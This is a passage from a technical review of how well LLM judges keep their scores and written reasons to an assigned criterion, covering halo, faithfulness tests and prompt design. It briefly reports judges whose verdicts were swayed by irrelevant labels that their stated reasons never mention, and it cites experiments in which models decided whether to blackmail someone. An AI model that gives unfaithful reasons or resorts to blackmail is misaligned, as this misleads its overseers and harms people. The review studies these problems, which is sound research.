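- Strong system: (5, 5), (5, 4), (4, 5), (4, 4)
- Weak system: (2, 2), (2, 1), (1, 2), (1, 1)

Across all eight summaries, fluency and consistency scores have a correlation of 0.90 because one system is better at both. Within each system, the correlation is zero. A judge that gave exactly these scores would therefore show a high correlation even though it kept the two criteria separate.

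Suppose a second judge ignores the criterion and always gives a summary the average of its two correct marks. Its scores for the two criteria correlate at 1.00, not far above the perfect judge's 0.90, and its fluency scores correlate at 0.97 with the correct fluency marks. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that early studies validated LLM judges mainly by their correlation with human scores. This judge would do very well on that test.

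*Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) found much the same in 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners. The study combined the marks of twelve trained raters and adjusted for each rater's strictness. The marks for overall quality had rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with those for complexity, logicality and willingness to communicate. GPT-4.1 matched the human ranking on complexity better when prompted to score overall quality (0.93) than when prompted to score complexity (0.85). Some of the correlation between the human marks may be a halo effect, since the raters gave their overall marks first.

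Random error complicates the comparison with people, because it lowers correlations. If the errors on the two criteria are independent,

observed correlation = real correlation × √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score)

where reliability is the share of a score's variance that is not random error. Suppose the real correlation is 0.80. A person whose scores have a reliability of 0.60 would show a correlation of 0.48, and a steadier judge with a reliability of 0.95 would show 0.76. The judge would appear to have more halo, although neither rater let one criterion affect the other.

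Bannò and colleagues propose removing each text's overall level before comparing scores. They put the scores for all ten aspects on a common scale, average them for each essay, and look for aspects that fall unusually far above or below that average. The second judge in the example would fail this test because it never scores a summary's two qualities differently.

GPT-4.1 was about as good as a single human rater at finding an essay's weak and strong aspects. The measure gives more weight to precision than to completeness, and guessing scores about 12 out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 33.7 on weak aspects, compared with 31.4 for the human, and 32.0 on strong aspects, compared with 34.6 for the human. The comparison slightly favored the human because each rater's marks were part of the reference.

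### Criteria and overall verdicts on Arena-Hard Auto

Arena-Hard Auto is a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions, on which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges make these comparisons on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Each judge gave all five verdicts in one response, with a brief justification for each, and then an overall verdict. The prompt told the judge not to mix criteria.

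In one set of comparisons, the average rank correlation between criteria was above 0.93 for most pairs. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges could not meaningfully distinguish the criteria. That may be right, but they had no human scores for comparison, and the models under evaluation ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. OPT-125M's answers are likely to be wrong, incomplete and badly written at once, like the weak system's summaries in the example. When the judges assessed criteria in isolation, their scores changed a great deal but the ranking of models stayed largely the same, which real differences in quality could also explain.

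Feuer and colleagues also introduce a measure called schematic adherence, which tests whether the overall verdict follows from the verdicts on the criteria. For judgment *i*, let *o*ᵢ be the overall score and *f*ᵢⱼ the score on criterion *j*. They fit the regression

*o*ᵢ = *β*₀ + Σⱼ *β*ⱼ*f*ᵢⱼ + *ε*ᵢ

and a second version that adds squares and products of the criterion scores. Schematic adherence is the larger of the two *R*² values, meaning the share of the variance in overall scores that the criterion scores explain. The rest is unexplained:

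| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The figure of over 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B shows that the overall verdict had little to do with the five criterion scores, perhaps because the judge relied on something other than those five criteria. The figure doesn't measure leakage between criteria.

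There are also more innocent explanations. The prompt told judges to decide how much each criterion should count for the question at hand. A more accurate but duller answer might deserve to win on a medical question and lose on a request for a poem. If the criterion scores were identical in the two cases, a regression with one set of weights for all questions couldn't predict both verdicts. The software may also have added noise by recording a tie when it could not find a verdict in the judge's response. This happened for 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion verdicts in the runs without reasoning, compared with 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's.

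The paper's other measure, psychometric validity, is more directly about whether the criteria are distinct. It averages three quantities, each of which is itself an average over criteria or pairs of criteria:

*R* = ⅓ · [*α* + CLR′ + (1 − HTMT)]

- *α* is Cronbach's alpha, which is high when scores on one criterion are consistent from question to question.
- CLR, the cross-loading ratio, comes from a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors behind many scores. It divides the strength of a criterion's link to its own factor by that of its strongest link to any other. CLR′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(CLR − 1.5))) rescales this to between 0 and 1.
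- HTMT, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, divides the average correlation between two criteria by the typical correlation within each. It is near 1 when the criteria are indistinguishable.

Combining *α*, CLR and HTMT into a single index, *R*, can hide the problem an auditor is looking for. Suppose a judge gives each answer the same score on every criterion, with *α* = 0.95, CLR = 1 and HTMT = 1. Its *R* is (0.95 + 0.27 + 0) / 3, or about 0.41. A judge that separates the criteria better but scores erratically might have *α* = 0.30, CLR = 1.5 and HTMT = 0.5, which gives (0.30 + 0.50 + 0.50) / 3, or about 0.43. The two judges have nearly the same *R* but very different faults, so an auditor should look at the components separately.

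### Residual halo in essay scores

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to subtract real differences between texts before measuring halo. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. Twelve judges from four providers scored 977 Portuguese essays three times each. In each response, a judge scored all five competencies of Brazil's national school-leaving exam, giving each competency a mark from 0 to 200 in steps of 40.

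A statistical model then estimated what mark to expect from each judge. For neighbouring marks *k* − 1 and *k*,

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *q* − *s* − *d* − *r* − *t*ₖ

Here *q* is the essay's overall quality, *s* the judge's severity, *d* the difficulty of the competency, *r* the effect of the repetition, and *t*ₖ the difficulty of reaching mark *k*. The residual is the actual mark minus the expected one. If the model expects 130 for grammar and 110 for argument, and the judge gives 160 for both, the residuals are +30 and +50. If a judge's residuals for different competencies consistently rise and fall together across essays, its marks share something that the essay's overall quality doesn't explain.

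Sunkavalli standardised each judge's residuals, correlated them for all ten pairs of competencies, and took the average as the judge's residual halo. Across the twelve judges, this averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The judges' raw correlations were much higher, at 0.48 to 0.79, and the human marks for the same essays had a raw correlation of 0.64. Sunkavalli doesn't treat the raw figures as evidence of halo, because they mostly reflect real differences in ability.

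The planned comparison was with trained human raters who had scored two sets of English essays on several traits. Their residual halo was 0.00 to 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, with a pooled baseline of 0.148. The LLM judges' mean was 0.116 above that baseline, just over the 0.10 margin Sunkavalli had set in advance. But the judges and the human raters had scored different essays, in different languages, on different criteria.

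Sunkavalli then had eleven of the judges mark the English essays on the same traits as the people, and fitted one model to everybody's marks for each set. (The provider had withdrawn access to the twelfth judge.) This reversed the result:

| English essays | Judges' residual halo | Judges' median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

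On both sets, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone person. Using the same traits eliminated one source of unfairness, because the model may remove more of the real differences on one marking scheme than on another. But the people's halo figures rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59, although their marks had not changed, because a different set of raters determined the expected marks.

The likely reason is that eleven language models now outnumbered the two people, so the models' scores largely determined each essay's estimated quality. If a person scored an essay higher than the models did, that person's residuals would tend to be positive on every trait. The calculation counts this as halo, even if the person judged each trait on its merits and the models underrated the essay. The reversal therefore doesn't show that people have more halo than LLM judges. Sunkavalli considers the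 question unresolved, and the data offer no credible evidence that the LLM judges were worse than trained raters.

### Summary judges, experts and crowd workers

The most favourable results for LLM judges come from *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. Its two judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, scored all 1,600 SummEval summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, with a separate prompt for each criterion. The researchers calculated each score from the probabilities each judge gave to the digits 1 to 5, so the judges wrote no reasons.

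To see whether a rater separates two criteria, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between its scores on them, as if the scores came from two different raters. High agreement suggests that the rater is scoring the same thing twice. The table summarises the six pairs of criteria. The human figures use the median score of three experts and, separately, of five crowd workers.

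| Source of scores | Mean alpha | Mean alpha, ignoring signs | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.05 | 0.27 | −0.20 | 0.52 |
| Crowd workers | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.10 | 0.34 | −0.42 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.30 | 0.28 |

By the measure in the first column, both judges separated the criteria about as sharply as the experts did, and far more sharply than the crowd did. The gap between the judges and the crowd narrows when the signs are ignored, because positive and negative values no longer cancel out. The judges also grouped the criteria differently from the experts. The clearest example is consistency and fluency, which had a value of 0.43 in the experts' scores but −0.42 in Gemma 3's, the most negative of any pair for that judge.

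Alpha makes separation look sharper than it is when a judge uses different parts of the scale for different criteria. Suppose a judge gives four summaries 5, 4, 5 and 4 for consistency, and 3, 2, 3 and 2 for fluency. The two sets of scores rise and fall together, so their correlation is 1, but their alpha is −0.40 because each fluency score is two points lower. Both judges in the study gave high scores for consistency and much lower ones for fluency. Some of their apparent separation could therefore come from scoring fluency harshly rather than judging it independently.

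The two human groups also look more alike when compared by correlation than by alpha. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, analysed the same SummEval ratings and found a mean correlation between criteria of 0.543 for the crowd and 0.438 for the experts. That gap is much smaller than the one between their alphas of 0.45 and 0.05. Without the same correlations for Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, it is hard to say how close the two models are to the experts.

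In the study of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, the researchers also recorded each judge's internal activity just before it gave a score. They used a sparse autoencoder to break that activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. For each criterion, they selected the features that were active disproportionately often on either the summaries experts had rated high or those they had rated low. This left 42 to 87 features per criterion.

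They then repeated the selection on two separate halves of the data. The two selections overlapped by 86% for Gemma 3 and 83% for Qwen 3.5 when the criterion was the same, but by 62% and 40% when it differed. The researchers conclude that the judges represent each criterion differently. But changing the criterion changed both the judge's prompt and the expert ratings used to select the features. Even if a judge's internal activity were identical under every prompt, selecting with different ratings would give somewhat different features. A better test would keep the ratings fixed and change only the prompt.

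Simple statistical models trained on these features predicted the experts' ratings better than the judges' scores did in seven of eight cases. For fluency, Gemma 3's scores had an alpha of −0.42 with the experts' ratings, while the statistical model's predictions reached 0.56. Part of the improvement came from learning the experts' scale, since a model trained only on Gemma 3's probabilities for the five scores reached 0.38. The remaining gap suggests that Gemma 3 encodes information about fluency that its scores don't convey, but it doesn't show that Gemma 3 uses that information when scoring.

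### Why the studies disagree

Differences in the prompt probably explain part of the disagreement. Feuer and colleagues asked for scores on all the criteria in one response, as did Sunkavalli, while the summary judges were given one criterion at a time. In a follow-up test by Sunkavalli, scoring each criterion in a separate call cut the median residual halo of six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16. The fluency prompt for Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 also left out the source article, which ruled out much of the leakage from consistency to fluency that Hu, Gao and colleagues found.

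Correlations between criteria also depend on the task. Arena-Hard Auto compared models of very different ability, which would produce high correlations even with a perfect judge. In SummEval, experts rated most summaries near the top for consistency and fluency, but their ratings for coherence and relevance varied more. Differences in overall quality were therefore less able to make all four scores rise and fall together.

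Within Sunkavalli's panel, newer versions of a model did not reliably have less halo. It fell from 0.38 to 0.16 between Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, but rose from 0.25 to 0.49 between Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both had 0.22. Feuer and colleagues' judges are the oldest of the three groups and their results look worst, but we can't tell from these studies whether the models' age is the reason. That would require running old and new judges on the same texts with the same prompts, which none of the studies does across the three groups.

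The human baseline may matter as much as the judge. Feuer and colleagues had none, and Sunkavalli's comparison changed direction when the instrument and calibration changed. In SummEval, the crowd ratings are a weak baseline. Narayanan found that scores from a judge built on Qwen2.5-32B correlated with the experts' scores at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the criterion, but with the crowd's at only 0.03 to 0.07. The experts' scores predicted the crowd's just as poorly.

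Halo alone doesn't explain this. If crowd workers had simply rated overall quality four times, their scores should have tracked the experts' overall scores, but that correlation was only 0.07. The experts also rated the summaries twice and could see one another's first scores the second time, while the crowd workers rated once, without seeing anyone else's scores. The extra round may have helped the experts separate the criteria. An auditor who wants to know whether a judge's halo is excessive should therefore compare the judge with experts who worked from the same definitions, and report how those experts were asked to rate.

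### What scores cannot reveal about the reasons

A correlation between fluency and consistency scores doesn't show what caused it. Factual errors may have lowered the fluency scores, clumsy sentences may have lowered the consistency scores, or something else, such as length, may have affected both. The correlation also doesn't show which summaries were affected, so a developer can't use it to find the rationales that need attention.

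The pattern of scores also can't show what the judges' written reasons contain. Sunkavalli limited responses to 100 tokens, enough for scores but not for reasons, and Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 wrote no reasons. The judges in Feuer and colleagues' paper wrote brief justifications, but both of the paper's measures use only the scores.

In the example with eight summaries, a score audit would clear the judge whose marks were all correct, even if that judge cited date errors in its fluency rationales. The audit would flag the judge that gave the same average under both criteria, even if that judge wrote only about grammar and word choice in its fluency rationales.

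## Whether the stated reasons moved the score

A scope check that reads only the rationale can't show whether the stated reasons determined the score. Testing that requires altering something and seeing how the score changes, as the experiments below do. None of them tests whether the reasons stay on an assigned criterion, although some of their methods could be adapted for that.

### Four combinations of rationale and verdict

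Suppose the boiler summary deserves a 4 for fluency because of its one clumsy phrase. The judge may or may not mention the missing decision, and the missing decision may or may not lower the score.

| Rationale | Fluency score | What happened | Result of a text-only scope check |
|---|---|---|---|
| In scope: "One phrase is clumsy." | 4, unaffected | The judge scored only the wording. | Passes, correctly |
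| In scope: "One phrase is clumsy." | 3, affected | The judge took a mark off for the missing decision and didn't say so. | Passes, and misses the leakage |
| Out of scope: "One phrase is clumsy, and the main decision is missing." | 4, unaffected | The judge mentioned the decision but didn't count it. | Flags a rationale whose score is sound |
| Out of scope: "One phrase is clumsy, and the main decision is missing." | 3, affected | The judge counted the decision and said so. | Flags a rationale whose score is contaminated |

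A text-only check flags both out-of-scope rationales but doesn't show which one has a contaminated score. Asking the checker whether the reasons are correct is unlikely to help. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, judges' ratings of correctness barely predicted how faithful the explanations were (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56).

The most worrying case is a judge whose reasons stay on the criterion while something else affects its score, and very similar cases are common. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), six judges chose the better of two responses and gave a reason. The responses carried irrelevant labels, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, which were then swapped. Claude 3 Haiku chose the first of two stories 71 percentage points more often when that story had the newer date, and never mentioned the date. For GPT-4o, the difference on factual questions was 30 points,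 again with no mention. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 cited the dates in about half of their reasons on factual questions, but almost never on stories, where the dates still shifted their choices by about 30 points. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), a smaller study of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, found no reason that mentioned a label.

These judges were choosing the better response overall, and a date is not another criterion. A judge might be more willing to mention a missing decision than a date, because a missing decision sounds like a proper reason.

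A judge's reasons can also mention a cue that didn't visibly affect its verdict. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) examined judges' reasons when one answer displayed citations. Some reasons, especially GPT-5.5's, mentioned the citations even though the verdict was a tie. The paper distinguishes noticing a cue from using it, but treats keywords in the reasons only as supporting evidence, since a tie doesn't prove that the citations had no influence.

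### Editing the reasons and regenerating the score

If a judge writes its reasons before its score, a researcher can edit the reasons and have the judge score again. Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025) did this in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?* with judges that follow the design of Kartáč and colleagues. Each judge lists up to eight errors, each with an explanation and a severity from 1 to 5, and then gives a score from 1 to 5.

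In the notation used earlier, the judge draws its score from *P*(*s* | *t*, *i*, *c*, *a*), where *a* is now the list of errors. The researchers keep the text, source and criterion the same, replace *a* with an edited list *a*′, and draw a new score from *P*(*s* | *t*, *i*, *c*, *a*′).

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B, all old models, on three datasets. The judges assessed stories from HANNA for coherence, relevance and complexity, summaries from SummEval for consistency, coherence and relevance, and summaries from QAGS for consistency only. The researchers left out fluency and any text in which the judge had found no errors.

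The table gives the percentage of scores that changed after each edit, from the least to the most responsive of the three judges.

| Edit to the list of errors | HANNA | SummEval | QAGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity numbers lowered by 2 | 21–35 | 22–48 | 21–42 |
| Severity numbers raised by 2 | 22–57 | 28–68 | 21–60 |
| Explanations reworded as 2 levels milder | 34–59 | 39–47 | 19–32 |
| Explanations reworded as 2 levels harsher | 19–20 | 33–60 | 8–29 |
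| Numbers and wording both 2 levels milder | 65–93 | 55–86 | 43–56 |
| Numbers and wording both 2 levels harsher | 26–75 | 61–79 | 36–59 |
| One error deleted | 6–28 | 22–49 | 34–37 |
| Two errors deleted | 7–51 | 30–41 | 36–80 |
| One invented error added | 7–26 | 23–38 | 19–36 |
| Two invented errors added | 8–27 | 30–50 | 24–45 |
| One critical error added | 19–44 | 50–71 | 24–51 |

Changing the severity by one level generally had a smaller effect than changing it by two. Changing the numbers and the wording together had the largest effect, and the researchers concluded that the judges' scores often depended more on how bad an error sounded than on its number.

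Of the edits, deletion comes closest to testing scope. In a representative case, deleting every error but one changed only 32% to 37% of Nemotron's consistency scores on SummEval. Deleting errors sometimes moved scores the wrong way, lowering them in about 1% to 3% of cases and in up to 18% for some combinations of judge and aspect.

For the critical error, the researchers marked the whole text as one fault of the highest severity that "completely compromises the quality of this text" on the chosen aspect. Depending on the judge, 56% to 81% of story scores stayed the same. Even the high scores that changed did not fall to the lowest score.

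Terentowicz and colleagues conclude that the explanations have limited faithfulness, which is fair if an explanation is supposed to contain everything behind the score. But the judge could still read the story, and the planted error was false and named no particular fault. A careful human marker who found such a note in their own handwriting might also ignore it. When a genuine error is removed from the list, the judge can find it again in the text. The experiment therefore shows that the written list doesn't fully control the score, but not that the errors on the original list weren't the real reasons for it.

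### Calculating the score from the reasons

Not letting the judge choose the score removes the doubt about the last step. TIGERScore, the earlier judge that also marks spans, gives each error a penalty and adds up the penalties. Terentowicz and colleagues note that this makes the explanation fully faithful to the final score, but that the scores correlate less well with human ratings.

This drawback may be avoidable. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a system in which a judge fills in a fixed checklist and cites evidence for its decisions. A formula fitted to 200 human-scored texts then turns the results into a score. On student essays, with GPT-4o as the judge, RULERS's agreement with human scores was 0.71 on quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and large disagreements count more heavily. Asking GPT-4o directly for a score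 gave 0.44. The direct scores weren't fitted to human scores, so the main comparison favors RULERS, though Hong and colleagues report that fitting alone doesn't explain the gains.

CheckEval, an older method that combines checklist answers without fitting them to human scores, is a fairer comparison here. Across four judges, on the essays and on a set of summaries, its scores were closer to human scores than direct scoring was in six of eight cases, although in two of those six the difference was smaller than the standard error.

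Adding up penalties also makes it easy to see how much an out-of-scope point changed the score. If the boiler summary starts at 5 and loses one mark for the clumsy phrase and one for the missing decision, deleting the second penalty gives 4. But the judge still decides how large each penalty is. It could take two marks off for the clumsy phrase because the decision is missing, and the list of penalties wouldn't show that the missing decision had lowered the score.

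### Labels that change verdicts and explanations

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, changed what the judge was told about two summaries and measured the effect on both the verdict and the explanation. They used five conditions:

- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: labels that say which summary comes from a language model and which from a traditional extraction program.
- Flip: the same labels, swapped.
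- Placebo: official-looking labels that carry no information.
- Reveal-After: swapped labels first, then the true ones.

Real differences in quality would have obscured the effect of the labels, because the judges nearly always preferred language models' summaries to extracted ones. Most of the experiments therefore used two paraphrases by the same language model, one of them labelled as the program's work. Two people compared a sample of 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

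To measure anchoring in verdicts, the researchers compare each labelled condition with Blind. Let *F* be the rise in the share of verdicts for the summary that the label favours, *O* the rise for the other summary and *T* the rise in ties, with any fall counted as zero. Then

Label anchoring = *F* / (*F* + *O* + *T*)

Anchoring in explanations is measured on the cases where the verdict stayed the same. Each explanation is converted into a vector to calculate how far it has moved from the Blind explanation, and whether it is closer to a description of the favoured label or of the other one.

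They also tested two remedies. The first asks the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the second, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each summary under each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, and may not edit the notes afterwards. It then gives scores from 0 to 5 using only the notes. Finally, it combines the scores into a verdict and justifies the verdict from the notes.

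The counts for Gemma 2 9B, over 1,000 pairs, show the main result:

| Prompt | Labels | Ties | First summary | Second summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | Blind | 0 | 540 | 460 |
| Direct verdict | Truth | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Criteria first | Blind | 840 | 97 | 63 |
| Criteria first | Truth | 215 | 680 | 105 |
| Proof-Before-Preference | Blind | 937 | 34 | 29 |
| Proof-Before-Preference | Truth | 925 | 39 | 36 |

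Naming the criteria did not prevent the judge's shift, but Proof-Before-Preference nearly eliminated it. The other four judges, all small open models, followed a similar pattern. With true labels, anchoring was 1.00 for every judge under the direct prompt, 0.91 to 1.00 with criteria first, and 0.00 to 0.77 under Proof-Before-Preference. Anchoring is a fraction of whatever movement occurred, so it can be high even when verdicts hardly move. The 0.77 came from Qwen 2.5, whose verdicts for the favoured summary rose only from 58 to 68 in 1,000.

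When the judges saw the true labels after swapped ones, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts under the direct prompt and 5% to 22% under Proof-Before-Preference. Padding one summary with redundant text produced anchoring of 0.35 to 0.70 under the direct prompt, 0.90 to 0.97 with criteria first, and 0.00 to 0.18 under Proof-Before-Preference. Rewriting one summary in a more confident tone had similar effects.

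Explanations also changed when verdicts did not. The average distance between the two explanations was 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the published formula, that implies a cosine similarity of −0.5 or lower, which is hard to believe for two paragraphs about the same summaries, so the figure is best not taken literally. About 43% of Mistral's explanations leaned towards the label, compared with 25% to 35% of Llama's and at most about 10% for the others.

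The results for swapped labels are confusing. The paper's main text says judgments under the direct prompt barely moved towards the false labels, while its appendix describes strong anchoring. Mistral chose the first summary in all 1,000 pairs both before and after the swap, which suggests it wasn't following the labels. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

Much of Proof-Before-Preference's stability came from ties, which it returned for 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs. A tie was usually right on these pairs, but a judge that always answered "tie" would also have been perfectly stable. The procedure is useful for a single-aspect judge because a checker could remove out-of-scope notes before the scoring step. However, the published prompt still contains the document and both summaries, and the judge is only instructed not to use them when it scores.

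### Supporting a verdict is different from causing it

The consistency audit in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, published in September 2026, compares critiques written before the verdict with critiques written after it. The judges, Qwen 2.5 3B and GPT-OSS-20B, assessed whether answers to medical and scientific questions met a given criterion. GPT-OSS-120B then read the answer, criterion, critique and verdict, and checked whether the critique logically supported the verdict. A critique failed if it contradicted the verdict or was too vague to justify it.

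Critiques written after the verdict were more consistent with it than those written before it in seven of eight settings. A language model produces its output in order, so a critique written after the verdict cannot have influenced it. But a judge that already has a verdict can write the critique to fit it. PRIMEAPE's readers likewise recovered wrong verdicts from rationales as easily as correct ones.

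A critique written after the score might still describe the real reasons for it. If the judge gave a 3 because a decision was missing, and then writes that the decision is missing, the explanation is faithful even though its words had no effect on the score. Editing a rationale tests whether the written sentence influenced the score, but faithfulness depends on whether the fault did.

Written reasons seem to affect verdicts in general. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges mostly became less consistent when told to give a verdict without an explanation, though a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly on hard comparisons. This shows that writing something before the verdict usually helps consistency, but not which sentence affected the verdict.

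### Deleting the out-of-scope points

The editing method could directly test whether out-of-scope remarks changed the score. The judge gave the boiler summary a 3 for fluency, and its rationale included remarks about the date and the missing decision. An evaluator could delete those remarks, leave the rest of the rationale and the prompt unchanged, and have the judge generate the score again. If the new score is 4, the two out-of-scope remarks together lowered the original score by one mark.

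No published study appears to have done this. Terentowicz and colleagues deleted errors whether or not they belonged to the aspect being scored, so their results can't show how much the out-of-scope errors contributed. Their setup would need little change to test this. It already regenerates scores from edited error lists, and a checker or a person could first label each error as in or out of scope.

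A single change from 3 to 4 could be chance, so a researcher should regenerate the score many times from both the edited and unedited rationales and compare the averages. Suppose the average is 3.1 with the full rationale and 3.8 without the stray points. Deleting any complaint might raise the score a little, so it helps to also test a version that leaves out only the in-scope complaint. If that version averages 3.4, the two stray points together influenced the fluency score more than the clumsy phrase did.

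Deleting the stray points one at a time can mislead. The score might stay at 3 if you delete only the complaint about the date or only the one about the missing decision, but rise to 4 if you delete both, because either complaint was enough to lower it.

### The judge can still see the text

The largest problem is that the judge still has the summary and the minutes, so after the deletion it can find again that the decision is missing and give another 3. The researcher would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the stray points had not affected the score. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity for judges of images. If a verdict stays the same after the image is edited, the judge may be ignoring the image, or the edit may not have changed what the judge read from it.

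For fluency there is a simple remedy, because the criterion doesn't require the minutes. The researcher can regenerate the score with and without them. Suppose the average scores are:

| | Minutes shown | Minutes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Full rationale | 3 | 3 |
| Stray points deleted | 3 | 4 |

Here both the judge's own words and the minutes revealed the missing decision, and either was enough to lower the score. With the minutes shown, the deletion test alone would have detected no effect.

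*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to question answering. A second model lists the pieces of information in a question, identifies those that the first model's explanation doesn't credit, and removes them. The first model then answers the shortened question in a fresh context. If the second model made no mistakes, the uncredited information can't influence the new answer.

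They tested this on multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, measuring the correlation between how much each piece of information affected the answer and how often the explanation credited it. The correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma 4 12B. With an instruction to ignore the hint, it reached only 0.48 and 0.57, respectively.

Some influences are harder to remove with a judge. A judge of consistency needs the minutes, and to remove clumsy sentences from a summary, the researcher would have to rewrite them without changing the facts. This brings back the difficulty of making edits that affect only one aspect.

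### Problems with the edited rationale

Deleting a stray point from a rationale may not remove its influence on the rest. A judge that has noted the missing decision might describe the phrase about the boiler more harshly. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in a reasoning model's answers to 40 multiple-choice questions. They gave the model a hint that favoured a wrong answer and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the opening sentences of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no single sentence responsible. A deletion test would therefore tend to understate the influence of an out-of-scope fault.

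Edited text may also be unlike anything the model would have written. In experiments on models deciding whether to blackmail someone, Macar and colleagues found that sentences written by people or taken from elsewhere had almost no effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. Deleted ideas also tended to come back later in the reasoning, which matters for any judge that keeps reasoning before it gives a score. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) similarly found that training a model to forget a reasoning step generally changed its answers more often than inserting a mistake into the written reasoning did.

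Resampling avoids unnatural edits. The researcher keeps the boiler rationale up to the remark about the clumsy phrase, has the judge continue from there 100 times, and compares the fluency scores of continuations that mention the date or the decision with the scores of those that don't. If the first group averages 3.1 and the second 3.9, mentioning the date or the decision is associated with a score 0.8 lower. Some of that difference may come from other things in the continuations, such as extra complaints about wording, so the researcher should compare continuations that make similar points about fluency.

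## How scope checks are used in evaluation pipelines

A team that runs a judge every week would rather prevent off-criterion reasons than find them afterwards. It can change the prompt, how criteria are grouped into requests, and what the judge reads, and can later use tuning and monitoring. Most of the evidence on these steps concerns verdicts. Two of the systems below also use the judges' written reasons, but neither scores whether those reasons stay on the criterion.

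### Telling the judge to keep to the aspect

The easiest measure to add is an instruction in the judge's prompt. In OpeNLGauge, Kartáč and colleagues tell each of the five judges to identify only errors related to the named aspect and to ignore others, some of which the prompt lists. For every error, the judge must explain why it counts as an issue of that aspect. A judge that finds no such error should write "No Error" and give the top score. This last rule could help keep judges on the criterion, because a judge that has to report something might report an error that belongs to another aspect.

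The team tested these rules only as a group, together with an unrelated ban on outside knowledge. Removing them all had mixed effects on individual models and aspects, but on average it lowered the ensemble's correlation with human scores, by up to 5.6 percentage points. The experiment doesn't show how much of that drop came from the rule about other aspects, and it didn't examine whether the explanations strayed more without that rule. A similar instruction hardly helped GPT-3.5 in Hu, Gao and colleagues' experiments, so relying on the rule alone would be unwise.

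OpeNLGauge could also check scope when it merges the judges' lists of errors, but it doesn't. The merging prompt doesn't state the aspect or its definition, so the merging model has no basis for dropping an error that belongs to another aspect. Adding the definition would be easy, but it would clean up only the explanation, because the final score is the average of the five judges' own scores.

### One criterion per request, or all together

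A judge that assesses several criteria in one request has all their definitions in front of it, and by the time it reaches the third criterion it has already written about two others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, published in August 2026, tests whether this changes its verdicts. For a judge *M*, a text *t* and any two sets of criteria *R* and *R*′ that both contain criterion *r*, the verdict on *r* should be the same:

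*M*(*t*, *R*)[*r*] = *M*(*t*, *R*′)[*r*]

The researchers changed the set of criteria in four ways. They moved from separate to joint calls, compared smaller sets with larger ones, shuffled the order, and added criteria written for unrelated conversations. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same for Qwen3-32B, the largest of the four models they tested. HealthBench has yes-or-no verdicts on medical conversations. ResearchQA (scientific questions) and FLASK (general instructions) use five-point scales.

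| Change to the request | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls to joint call | 88.7 | 72.0 | 70.1 |
| Order shuffled | 90.0 | 74.0 | 70.3 |
| Unrelated criteria added | 89.2 | 72.6 | 69.4 |

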